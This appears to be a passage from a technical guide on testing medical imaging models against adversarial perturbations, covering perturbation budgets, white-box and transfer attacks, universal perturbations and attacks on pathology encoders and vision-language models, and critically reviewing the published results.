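Even AutoAttack isn't guaranteed to find the worst case. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy anyone has found, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). That paper describes software that automatically searches for better combinations of attacks.

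### Signs that a test was too weak

A weak attack only misleads people when the model appears to survive it. If 20 steps of PGD reduce accuracy to zero, a stronger attack would add nothing. When a paper or a vendor reports high robust accuracy, these are the signs to look for:

- The attack used few steps, or steps too small to cross the budget. The tester should keep doubling the number of steps until the result stops changing.
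- Each attack started from a single point. A run can get stuck on a low peak in the loss, and another start may avoid it.
- Robust accuracy stays above zero at a very large budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the whole image with another patient's. Unless the model gives every image the same answer, nearly all its answers should then be wrong.
- A one-step attack does as well as PGD or better. PGD searches more thoroughly, so this suggests that the gradients are leading it astray.
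- Perturbations from another model work better than those from the model itself. The white-box attacker knows more and should do at least as well. Shao and colleagues included attacks from other models partly as a check for this problem.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a network for everyday photographs, on 50,000 images. At the smallest budget they tried, two grey levels, FGSM cut accuracy by about half. Increasing the budget to 32 levels made almost no further difference. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives the error rate over that range as 63% to 69%. The error rate levelled off because of FGSM's limited ability to find changes that fool the network. It doesn't show that about a third of the photographs are safe from a change of 32 levels, because an attacker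 with the larger budget can use any change the smaller one allows, and many more.

Ma and colleagues' model for skin photographs shows the same problem in medicine. It classified 30.0% of images correctly under FGSM but 0.4% under PGD with the same perturbation budget. A tester who ran only FGSM would have concluded that nearly a third of the photographs were safe from attack.

### Choosing a budget

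Goodfellow and colleagues' argument implies that a model shouldn't change its diagnosis because of differences smaller than one grey level, since an ordinary greyscale file can't record them. Withstanding a change of one level is therefore a modest requirement, whoever the attacker is.

The largest change an attack should be allowed to make depends on the images. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed a change of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 64 grey levels. They justified this by noting that each pixel is essentially either ink or paper, so people can still read the digits easily. In an X-ray, however, a faint nodule may be only a few levels brighter than the lung around it, and an attacker allowed large changes could erase it. "No nodule" would then be the correct output for the altered image. Before settling on a maximum, the tester should show some altered images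 to a radiologist and ask whether the diagnosis has changed.

It's usually better to test a range of budgets than a single one. A model that fails at a quarter of a grey level and one that fails only at four levels would both score 0% in a test at eight. A reasonable series for an X-ray model would be a quarter, a half, one, two, four and eight grey levels, followed by a much larger budget to check that the attack works. The results form a curve, and which part of it matters depends on the threat model.

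### Why budgets in different papers don't match

Two papers can print the same budget and mean different things. The first reason is the intensity scale.

| Study | Budget as printed | Pixel scale | Size in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, smallest budget | 2 | 0 to 255 | 2 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, photographs | 0.007 | the network's own scale | 1 |
| Ma and colleagues | 1/255 | −1 to 1 | 0.5, if the limit applies after rescaling |
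| Shao and colleagues, smallest budget | 0.001 | 0 to 1 (assumed) | 0.26 |

Some of these changes are too small to survive being saved in an ordinary 8-bit image file. Ma and colleagues also tested a budget of 0.3/255, which is less than a third of a grey level on either reading of their scale, so rounding would restore every pixel to its original value. An attack this small could work only if the attacker can feed numbers directly into the network or the hospital's files have finer grey levels.

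The norm also matters, because some papers limit the distance over the whole image (the L2 norm) instead of the change to each pixel. The photograph model that fell from 35.1% to 28.3% had an L2 budget of 3. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image, on a scale from 0 to 1, that budget changes each number by about two grey levels, compared with one grey level for a per-pixel limit of 1/255. The attacker doesn't have to spread the change evenly, so no exact conversion exists.

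At higher resolution, a fixed L2 limit allows less change per pixel, while a fixed per-pixel limit lets the attacker change more pixels. For a greyscale image, an L2 distance of 0.88 allows every pixel to change by one grey level at 224 by 224, but by only about a fifth of a level at 1,024 by 1,024. Under a per-pixel limit, four times as many pixels with the same weights would move the sum in the linear example by 7.9 instead of 1.97. But a model trained on larger images would probably have smaller weights, so this doesn't prove that high resolution makes a model more fragile.

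It also matters whether the tester changes the image before or after the model shrinks it. Many models shrink the image first, which averages neighbouring pixels and can cancel out a fine pattern. If the threat is someone who edits the hospital's file, the tester should perturb the full-size image and compute the gradient through the shrinking step. Robust accuracy figures can't be compared unless each is reported with the norm, the intensity scale and the resolution.

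### Three medical models at 1/255

The best-known attack results on medical images come from Ma and colleagues, who tested three two-class models in 2019. The models detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. All three were ResNet-50 networks, a common 50-layer design, pretrained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. The white-box, untargeted attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD and a version of the Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack that takes PGD-like steps but aims to lower the correct class's score relative to the highest wrong-class score.

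| Attack, budget 1/255 | Eye: accuracy | Eye: AUC | Chest: accuracy | Chest: AUC | Skin: accuracy | Skin: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 0.82 | 94.0% | 0.61 | 87.6% | 0.79 |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 0.04 | 1.9% | 0.01 | 30.0% | 0.21 |
| BIM | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| PGD | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.4% | 0.01 |
| CW | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.2% | 0.00 |

All the many-step attacks succeeded on almost every image. The skin figures are less precise than the others because that test set had 533 images and the other two had thousands.

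The chest X-ray model had hardly learned to recognise a collapsed lung even before the attack. Its AUC was 0.61, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give. Its accuracy was 94%, which can happen with such a low AUC if nearly all the X-rays are healthy and the model usually answers "no finding". The attack reversed the model's answers, but this is weak evidence about a model that can recognise a collapsed lung. The eye and skin models were better at their tasks and failed just as completely.

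Ma and colleagues also trained chest models with three and four classes. With a budget of 0.3/255, FGSM reduced accuracy to 16.3% with two classes, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. They concluded that more classes make a model more vulnerable, which makes sense for an untargeted attack because there are more possible wrong answers. However, accuracy on unaltered images also dropped, from 94.0% to 84.3%, so the four-class model may have been easier to mislead partly because its predictions were less confident.

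### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

Ma and colleagues claimed that attacking medical images is "much easier" than attacking everyday photographs. Their attacks on medical images needed a budget of less than 1/255, while they said attacks on photographs need more than 8/255. Other researchers have repeated the claim.

The comparison isn't fair. The photograph figure comes from Kurakin and colleagues, whose targeted attack tried to make the network choose the least likely of 1,000 classes, such as calling a dog an aeroplane. The medical attacks were untargeted, and with two classes an attacker only has to push the image across one boundary. Kurakin and colleagues also used only about ten steps for a budget of eight grey levels. They measured budgets on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, while Ma and colleagues scaled their pixels from −1 to 1, where 1/255 may be only half a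 grey level.

Later results for untargeted attacks on photographs look much more like the medical ones, and they show that a budget of 8/255 isn't necessary. Shao and colleagues tested nine convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50. With a budget of 0.003, about three-quarters of a grey level if the pixels run from 0 to 1, AutoAttack reduced all nine to 0.6% accuracy or less. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Deforges, 2021) includes a photograph on which PGD with a budget of 1/255 misled every model tested, though this is a single image.

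Chest X-rays may still be easier to attack than photographs, but by a smaller margin. With a budget of 0.3/255, or about 0.0012, PGD reduced the two-class chest model's accuracy to 0.6%. With a similar budget of 0.001, PGD reduced the accuracy of Shao and colleagues' ResNet-50 on photographs to 28.2%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 13.2%. The photograph model also had 1,000 classes, which should have made the untargeted attack easier. However, the chest model had an AUC of only 0.61, and the studies trained their networks differently and may have used different pixel scales.

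The claim also treats medical images as one group, although FGSM left the skin model with 30.0% accuracy and the chest model with 1.9%. Settling the question would require training the same network on a two-class medical task and a two-class photograph task, bringing both to a similar AUC, and attacking them in the same way with budgets set in grey levels. The current evidence supports the weaker conclusion that undefended medical and photograph models both fail after a change of about one grey level.

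### Is the network too big?

Ma and colleagues offered two reasons for the vulnerability they saw. One was that medical images are full of fine biological texture, which gives an attacker more sensitive areas to exploit. The other, which they considered more important, was that networks designed for 1,000 kinds of everyday object are too large for a simple medical task. A network with far more parameters than it needs can fit its training images with a loss that rises steeply around each one. The researchers plotted the loss around several images and found much sharper peaks around the medical ones. But all their models were the same size, so the plots couldn't show that size was the cause.

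In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) trained a plain five-layer network and ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on chest X-rays, skin photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina. They trained each network ten times on different random splits of the data. On unaltered images, every network had an average accuracy between 95% and 97.5%. The table gives accuracy after 20 steps of PGD.

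| Images (budget) | Five-layer network | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (1) | 88.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Skin photographs (0.1) | 92.6% | 53.3% | 38.2% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| Retinal scans (2) | 78.4% | 55.9% | 35.2% | 38.0% | 36.1% |

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that simpler networks are more robust and advise hospitals without security expertise to choose the smallest model that performs adequately. This appears to strongly support the idea that oversized networks are to blame for vulnerability to attack.

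The details are less convincing. Going from 8 to 20 layers lowered robust accuracy on all three kinds of image, but there is no consistent trend beyond 20 layers, and robust accuracy on skin photographs rose slightly. Results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points for ResNet-8 on chest X-rays. The researchers chose the budget in each row that produced the largest gap between the best and worst networks, so the table shows the effect at its strongest. They don't state the unit of the budget, although 1/255 seems likely. The four ResNets also have identical clean accuracies on skin photographs and retinal scans, to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

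The five-layer network accounts for most of the effect, and it may not be small. Based on the description of its layers, it has about 8.5 million parameters, while the standard ResNet-20 has about 0.27 million. If Rodriguez and colleagues used the standard version, their "simplest" network had about 30 times as many parameters as one of the more "complex" networks. It also differs from the ResNets in having large filters and lacking the shortcuts between layers that define a ResNet. Depth or design could explain its robustness just as well as size could.

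The attack may also have been too weak for this network. On chest X-rays, the network kept 88.8% accuracy under FGSM and 88.4% under PGD, so 19 more steps lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The network might be close to linear over that range, in which case one step is enough, or its gradients might be a poor guide for the attack. AutoAttack has a gradient-free component that could help distinguish these explanations. Until someone runs that test, the advice to choose the smallest model rests on one unusual network.

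### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

Paschali and colleagues found evidence of the opposite pattern in 2018. They trained three networks to sort skin photographs into ten classes, using half of a collection of 1,300 images. Inception-v4, which has more than 100 layers, and MobileNet, designed to be compact, were almost equally accurate on unaltered images, but MobileNet did worse under attack.

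| Model | Unaltered | Noise | Average over all attacks | Lowest result for any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 71.0% | 69.3% | 64.1% | 44.9% |
| Inception-v4 | 81.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% | 41.1% |
| MobileNet | 80.0% | 64.7% | 56.4% | 21.3% |

Judged by test accuracy alone, Inception-v4 and MobileNet looked equally good, and Inception-v3 looked worst. The same researchers found the same pattern with brain scans, where U-Net and DenseNet performed equally well until they were attacked.

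Paschali and colleagues used FGSM and two other methods that try to change the image as little as possible, and they took the perturbations from separately trained models. The two other methods hardly reduced accuracy, so averaging them with FGSM hides most of the damage to all three networks. A worst-case test would count each image as a failure if any attack succeeded, so accuracy would be no higher than in the last column. The gap between Inception-v4 and MobileNet is about 20 percentage points in that column, compared with seven in the averages, so the main finding still holds. However, the paper doesn't state a perturbation budget, and a white-box attack might have reduced the accuracy of all three networks to zero.

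Paschali and colleagues suggested that deeper classifiers are more resistant to attack, while Rodriguez and colleagues concluded almost the opposite four years later. Neither study changed depth while keeping everything else the same. Nobody can yet predict a model's robustness from its size or its clean accuracy, so the tester has to attack the actual model.

### Models that draw outlines or build images

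Many medical models perform tasks other than diagnosis. A segmentation model, for example, labels every pixel to outline a tumour or a part of the brain, so an attacker can aim for a particular wrong outline. Dong and colleagues point out that the equation stays the same and only the loss changes.

For their brain scans, Paschali and colleagues used a targeted method called dense adversarial generation. The attacker first draws a false outline. At each selected pixel, the software then computes the gradient that would raise the false label's score and lower the correct label's score. It adds up these gradients, changes the scan in that direction, and repeats until the model's outline is close to the false one.

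The attacker tried to make the model produce three false outlines. In the first, the whole brain became background. In the second, a small share of pixels received a random wrong label. In the third, the only change was that one structure became slightly larger. DenseNet's Dice overlap with the expert's outline was 0.86 on unaltered scans. It dropped to between 0.42 and 0.60 when the attacker tried to erase the brain, but only to between 0.79 and 0.82 when the attacker tried to enlarge one structure.

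The enlargement could be the most serious attack for a patient, even though it looks like the mildest. A false outline that leaves out the whole brain is obvious to anyone who looks. A tumour that appears slightly bigger barely changes an average over all the structures, but it could change the treatment or the result of a drug trial. The tester should therefore also measure the size of the structure the attacker targets, and how closely the model's outline matches the false one.

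The perturbations were larger than the paper suggests. It describes the average squared difference between the original and altered scans, 0.002 to 0.004, as extremely small. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as the paper's equations imply, this corresponds to a typical change of 11 to 16 grey levels. That is more than ten times what Ma and colleagues allowed, so comparing the two studies can't show whether segmentation is harder to attack than classification.

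Reconstruction models work at an earlier stage, turning the scanner's measurements into a picture. In MRI, the measurements are radio signals, and a neural network can produce the picture from fewer of them, which shortens the scan. Because the model outputs a picture instead of a label, the tester looks for the alteration to the signals that changes the picture most. The budget limits how much the signals can be altered, since a limit in grey levels would mean little for them.

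This kind of failure could be harder to catch, because the radiologist sees the network's picture with no correct one to compare it to. But every reconstruction method produces a different picture when the signals change, so a fair test should also attack a conventional method, with the same limit on how much the signals can change. The network adds a risk only if its picture changes more than the conventional method's, or if the changes look like real anatomy or disease. Measuring the overall difference between pictures can't show whether the changes look real, so a radiologist should review the worst cases.

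## Testing with attacks built on a different model

A white-box attack needs the model's parameters, which a vendor may refuse to share. A tester can instead compute perturbations on a different model, called a surrogate, as an outside attacker would, and try them on the target, the model under test. The choice of surrogate can decide the result. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) attacked eye-disease models that had an average AUC of 0.94 on unaltered images. Under attack, the AUC ranged from 0.00 to 0.86 depending on the surrogate.

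### Why perturbations transfer

The earlier linear toy model shows when a perturbation will work on a second model. An FGSM change of one grey level raised the toy model's sum by 1.97, more than the 1.52 needed for one patient's image to cross the threshold.

If the attacker takes the signs from a surrogate, the change raises the target's sum at pixels where the two models' weights have the same sign and lowers it where they differ. If the signs match on 75% of pixels, the sum rises by 0.98, only half the full effect, and the attack fails. To succeed, the attack needs a match on about 89% of pixels, or on 69% if the attacker may change each pixel by two grey levels. Two unrelated models would match on about half the pixels, and the effects would cancel. A transferred attack therefore needs some similarity between the models, and usually a larger budget than a white-box attack.

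In a real network, the threshold corresponds to the decision boundary, the set of images at which the model's answer changes. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Tramèr and colleagues, who found that the boundaries of different models lie closer to each other, on average, than to the images. A perturbation that moves an image across one model's boundary will therefore often move it across another's.

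Models can resemble each other because they share an architecture, starting weights or training data. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "surrogate bias" for differences in architecture and training data that weaken a transferred attack.

### Setting up the test

The tester should train several surrogates, each differing from the target in a known way, and report the results for each one separately. Two architectures, two kinds of starting weights (pretrained on ImageNet or random) and two sets of training patients give eight surrogates for each target. A buyer who doesn't know how the vendor built the model can still train a range of surrogates and report the results for the one whose attacks do the most damage.

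This test assumes that the attacker never sees the target model's outputs. The dishonest dermatologist in the insurer example does see them and could use them to improve the surrogate model, so the test may understate the risk in that case.

The budget needs tuning too. Bortsova and colleagues tried six budgets from 0.01 to 0.06, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, and chose 0.02 (about two and a half grey levels) as the largest change that still looked subtle in all their images. The changes were easiest to see in X-rays. The first authors judged this themselves by comparing altered and original images side by side, and they recommend a blinded study with medical experts as a better method.

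At larger budgets, a model might fail simply because the image is noisy. To check this, the researchers randomly shuffled each perturbation's values among the pixels. The shuffled version is a fairer control than standard noise because it keeps the same values and changes only their positions.

At a budget of 0.02, shuffled FGSM perturbations reduced the eye models' AUC from 0.86 to 0.85, while the same perturbations unshuffled reduced it to 0.44. (These models started from random weights, which is why their AUC on unaltered images was below 0.94.) At 0.06, the shuffled noise reduced it to 0.73 and the attack to 0.33, so ordinary degradation could account for about a quarter of the apparent damage at that budget. Shuffled noise reduced the chest X-ray models' AUC only slightly at any budget and did not reduce the pathology models' AUC.

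FGSM also did more damage than PGD to the eye models, whose AUC was 0.56 under PGD at a budget of 0.02. This would suggest a faulty attack in a white-box test, but it can happen with correctly implemented attacks in a transfer test, because PGD's many small steps may fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. FGSM's perturbations are also larger overall, because it changes nearly every pixel by the full budget. Transfer tests should therefore include both attacks.

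### What starting weights change

Bortsova and colleagues trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks for each of three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral in 88,702 retinal photographs, 14 findings in the 112,120 chest X-rays of ChestX-ray14, and cancer that had spread to the lymph node in 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue. The table gives the AUC at a budget of 0.02, averaged over FGSM, PGD and both architectures. For these results, the surrogates and targets were trained on the same images.

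| Target's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Architecture | Eye | Chest | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random | No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | Same | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Random | Random | Same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random | ImageNet | Same | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet | Random | Same | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
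| ImageNet | ImageNet | Different | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random | Random | Different | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random | ImageNet | Different | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | Random | Different | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

When the surrogate and target eye models shared an architecture and were both pretrained on ImageNet, the attack almost perfectly reversed the target's ranking of images. When only the target was pretrained, its AUC stayed at 0.80, so a tester who trained every surrogate from random weights would have missed most of the weakness.

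Pretraining could make two models similar in two ways. Networks of the same architecture begin with identical weights, and training may leave many of those weights close to where they started. The networks may also keep using patterns they learned from photographs. Two different architectures can't have identical weights, yet pretraining still made attacks between them more damaging on eye images (0.24 instead of 0.55) and chest images (0.50 instead of 0.64). The patterns learned from photographs must therefore account for at least part of the effect.

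Pretraining had the opposite effect in pathology. With a shared architecture, the AUC under attack was 0.61 for pretrained pairs and 0.41 for randomly initialised pairs. Bortsova and colleagues connect this to how much each task gained from pretraining. Pretraining raised the AUC on unaltered images by 0.08 for eyes, by 0.03 for chests and not at all for pathology, so the pathology models may have kept little of what they learned from photographs. This explanation is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish a trend. It also doesn't explain why pretraining made the attacks less effective rather than making no difference.

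The researchers disagree with Ma and colleagues' claim that medical models are especially easy to attack, because in their own black-box tests the perturbations became visible before they did the most damage. However, they tested the range of perturbation budgets only on randomly initialised models. Pretraining is more common in medical imaging, and their pretrained eye models failed completely at a budget they called subtle.

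### Separate and scarce training data

An outside attacker may not have the target model's training images. To simulate this, Bortsova and colleagues split the patients in each collection into two halves. They trained the targets on the first half and the surrogates on the first half, the second half, or half of the second half. All the models in this table started from random weights.

| Surrogate's training images | Eye: same architecture | Eye: different | Chest: same | Chest: different | Pathology: same | Pathology: different |
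|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as target | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Other patients | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Other patients, half as many | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Training the surrogate on other patients weakened the attack in every column, most of all in pathology with a shared architecture. These patients still came from the same collection as the target's. A real attacker would more likely have images from another hospital, which might weaken transfer further, but the experiment didn't test that. Earlier medical studies, including Finlayson and colleagues and Paschali and colleagues, trained the surrogate on the target's own training data, so their black-box results apply to a well-informed attacker.

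The researchers then trained targets on a tenth as many images, about 3,900 eye photographs, 4,000 X-rays and 14,900 pathology images, and trained the surrogates on the large second half. The attack hardly worked on targets that started from random weights. When target and surrogate shared an architecture, the attack lowered the target's AUC from 0.61 to 0.60 for eyes, from 0.64 to 0.63 for chests and from 0.81 to 0.78 for pathology. The eye result means little, since a model with an AUC of 0.61 has learned hardly anything that an attack could disrupt. The pathology result is more convincing, since pathology models trained on ten times as many images fell from 0.87 to 0.67 under the same kind of attack.

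A small dataset doesn't by itself make a model easier to fool with attacks built on a surrogate. In pathology it made the attack harder, probably because a model trained on few examples learns different patterns than the surrogate does. These results don't cover white-box attacks, which the researchers didn't run on these models.

Scarce data can still increase the risk indirectly, because developers with few images usually start from a model pretrained on ImageNet. Small-data eye models with this pretraining had a much better AUC on unaltered images, 0.88, but it fell to 0.13 under attack. The AUC of pretrained chest models fell from 0.69 to 0.58, and that of pretrained pathology models from 0.79 to 0.73. Finlayson and colleagues suspected in 2018 that perturbations transfer more easily between medical models because the models are similar. These results support that idea, at least where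 pretraining helps the model.

Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical models consider avoiding common architectures, public data and ImageNet weights, and consider publishing less about a model's design. They still want developers to publish their evaluation methods and describe their test datasets. The recommended changes must not reduce performance much, which rules out giving up pretraining for their own eye models. Without pretraining, those models' AUC on ordinary patients would fall by 0.08, to protect against an attack that nobody has reported in a clinic.

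### One pattern for every image

The attacks described so far need a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that misleads the model on most images. An attacker who tampered with a hospital's software once could then add the same pattern to every scan without further computation.

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, built such patterns for seven architectures and three tasks: sorting skin photographs into seven classes, sorting retinal scans into four, and detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their program starts with a blank pattern and picks a training image at random. It computes an FGSM step for that image, adds the step to the pattern and keeps the total within the budget. It repeats this with more images, so the pattern gradually collects changes that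 work on many of them.

They measured the fooling rate, the share of images on which the pattern changes the model's answer. For Inception-v3 it was 90.0% on skin photographs, 73.9% on retinal scans and 79.8% on X-rays. Random patterns of the same size changed 11.8%, 3.4% and 3.0% of answers. The researchers allowed changes of about 10 grey levels for skin photographs and X-rays and 15 for retinal scans. They describe the perturbations as almost imperceptible, but these limits are four to six times those Bortsova and colleagues used.

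A model can be useless under attack even when its fooling rate looks moderate. Two of the architectures, VGG16 and VGG19, had fooling rates of about 50% on an X-ray test set that was half healthy and half pneumonia. Under attack, both classified nearly every X-ray as normal, including almost every case of pneumonia.

All of these were white-box attacks. When Hirano and colleagues tested patterns computed on Inception-v3 against the other architectures, the average fooling rate was about 45% for skin photographs, 10% for X-rays and 2% for retinal scans, the last hardly different from the rate for random noise. Every model had started from ImageNet weights and learned from the same images, which should have helped the patterns transfer. A fixed pattern can be tailored less closely than a perturbation made for one image, and in these experiments it seems to have depended on details of one architecture.

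Shared starting weights also help this attacker in the absence of medical images. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) computed universal perturbations for medical models from 100,000 everyday photographs alone. The perturbations fooled pretrained Inception-v3 models on about 80% of skin photographs and 50% of X-rays. They fooled randomly initialised models on 50% and 22%, even at twice the perturbation budget. For retinal scans, random starting weights gave no such protection at the doubled budget, where perturbations from photographs worked as well as those from the training scans.

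The attack needs the target model's parameters, so it isn't a true black-box attack. But it shows that if those parameters are public, a hospital can't protect the model by keeping its patients' images secret.

### Shared encoders in pathology

Many newer pathology tools use a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on millions of tissue images. This network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers called features, and a small classifier makes the diagnosis from them. If several products use the same encoder and anyone can download it, an attacker can get most of each product without contacting any of the vendors.

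Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, tested seven downloadable encoders. Computing one fixed pattern on UNI2-h from 900 images of bowel tissue took about 13 minutes on a single graphics card. The method adjusts the pattern to make the features of the altered images as different as possible from those of the originals, without aiming at any particular diagnosis. The classifier then receives features that no longer match what it learned.

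The classifiers had to recognise nine kinds of tissue in 7,180 images from 50 other patients. The pattern reduced accuracy with UNI2-h to 12.27%, about the same as guessing. It also reduced accuracy with Virchow2 from 97.23% to 25.52% and with Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%, although the researchers hadn't used either encoder to compute it. Random noise of the same size hardly changed accuracy. On images of six cancer types from another collection, the same pattern reduced accuracy by about 20%.

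These patterns transferred far better than those of Hirano and colleagues. One possible reason is the budget of 20 grey levels, about eight times that of Bortsova and colleagues. Another is that Wang and colleagues designed their method for transfer. They randomly masked parts of the computation and left out the attention layers, which compare different parts of an image, when computing gradients. Without these two changes, the pattern worked better on UNI2-h and worse on the other encoders. Similarly, larger steps always helped against UNI2-h but helped only up to a point against the others.

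The researchers suggest that independently trained encoders represent tissue in similar ways. The encoders do have separate training data. According to *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026), Virchow2 was trained on 3.1 million slides from a cancer centre in New York, and UNI2-h on more than 350,000 slides from Mass General Brigham. But their developers used the same training method, DINOv2, and all seven encoders in the attack study are vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small squares, by default 14 pixels wide in these experiments. The perturbation often shows a visible grid that lines up with the squares, so its success may owe as much to the encoders' shared design as to similar representations of tissue. Computing a perturbation on a vision transformer and testing it on a convolutional encoder would help to separate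 the two explanations, but the researchers left convolutional networks for later work.

Some encoders are even more closely related. CONCHv1.5, which learned to match tissue images with captions, started from the weights of UNI. In Bortsova and colleagues' experiments on eye images, shared starting weights gave the attacker the greatest advantage, so a vendor who switches between two such encoders may gain little protection. This needs testing, though, because the same study found the opposite effect in pathology.

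These results are for small images that the researchers had already cut from slides. A diagnostic product usually combines features from many such pieces. Wang and colleagues expect the damage to carry over to these products but didn't measure it. An attacker who alters the whole slide might need to know where the software will cut it, so that the perturbation lines up with the pieces. For a product built on a public encoder, the tester should compute the perturbation on that encoder, add it to the complete slide and run the product as a hospital would.

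### Models that read images and write text

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. It contains an image encoder, so an attacker can try to mislead it with an attack built on a similar encoder, called a surrogate. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) used four versions of CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with captions, as surrogates. Its 1,000 medical images included X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and skin photographs.

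The attack begins by writing a false but plausible diagnosis on a blank white picture. It then finds the part of the medical image that matters for the diagnosis and leaves it unchanged. It perturbs ten square areas of the background so that CLIP's features for the image move towards those of the written false diagnosis. A further term in the loss shifts the surrogate's attention from the diseased area to the background. LatAtk instead perturbs only the lesion, so there is no agreement on which part of an image to perturb for the best transfer.

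A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 1, with high scores for answers that changed the diagnosis but were still believable. The table shows the average scores for three of the six target models.

| Target | 4 grey levels | 8 grey levels | 16 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, general | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| MedVLM-R1, medical | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

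The scores rise with the budget, so the perturbations do affect models that the attacker never saw. Three earlier attacks scored between 0.37 and 0.40 on GPT-5. These scores don't measure the share of patients who would get a wrong diagnosis. Vision-language models also misread some unaltered medical images, and a judge looking for wrong but believable answers could give those errors a high score. Gemini's score hardly changed when the budget doubled from 4 to 8 levels, which would make sense if many of its errors were unrelated to the attack. A tester should therefore have the same judge score the answers to unaltered images and to images with shuffled noise. The scores may not apply to the successors of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

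### What attack success rate leaves out

Many transfer studies report an attack success rate, the share of images that the target model gets wrong after the attack. The rate depends on which images the researchers count. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly, but only 600 after an attack. Counting all 1,000 images gives a success rate of 40%. Counting only the 800 that the model first got right gives 25%, assuming the attack corrected none of the original errors. The 25% rate measures the effect of the attack because it leaves out the 200 images that the model already got wrong.

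*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), an April preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that the success rate is inadequate on its own. It covers seven attacks on seven networks, using four medical image datasets and perturbation budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels. The researchers computed each attack on one network and tested it on the others in the same family (convolutional networks or vision transformers). They also measured each perturbation's size and how much it changed the image's appearance.

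The success rate was almost unrelated to either measure. Across the whole range of budgets, transferred attacks succeeded 75.5% to 79.0% of the time on convolutional networks and 91.4% to 92.8% on vision transformers. The preprint concludes that success rate and perturbation size capture different aspects of an attack.

A simpler explanation is that the networks were already wrong before the attack. The researchers used networks with ImageNet weights "without fine-tuning", so none of them had learned the medical tasks, and the preprint gives no accuracy on unaltered images. A network that guesses among nine kinds of tissue is wrong 89% of the time without an attack, so a larger budget can't raise its error rate much. Wang et al. and Bortsova et al., who trained their classifiers on the medical task, generally found that larger budgets did more damage.

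The same problem affects the preprint's other findings, including its claim that perturbations transfer more evenly between vision transformers than between convolutional networks. Its most successful transferred attack, with a 92.3% success rate, combined the gradients of all the networks in a family. The target seems to have been one of those networks, in which case the attack wasn't black-box.

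The tester should still report more than a success rate. For each surrogate, the report should give the target's AUC on unaltered images, attacked images and images with shuffled noise, along with the attack budget in grey levels. It should also give the number of images for which an attack from at least one surrogate reversed the target's prediction, since an attacker can train several surrogates too.

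Testers need to measure separately how visible a perturbation is. They usually use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern in two images and equals 1 if the images are identical. Bortsova and colleagues point out that there is no accepted SSIM value below which people notice a change. The same perturbation budget also produced different SSIM values in eye photographs, X-rays and tissue images. Testers can use SSIM to rank perturbations of one kind of image, but only a test with the doctors who read those images can show whether they would notice a change.

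## Measuring performance on other hospitals, scanners and degraded images

Most changes between a model's training and its use involve no attacker. External validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training images, came late to radiology. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, compared models across three American hospital systems. They knew of no earlier study that had checked whether a neural network for radiology works on another hospital's images.

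### Setting up the test

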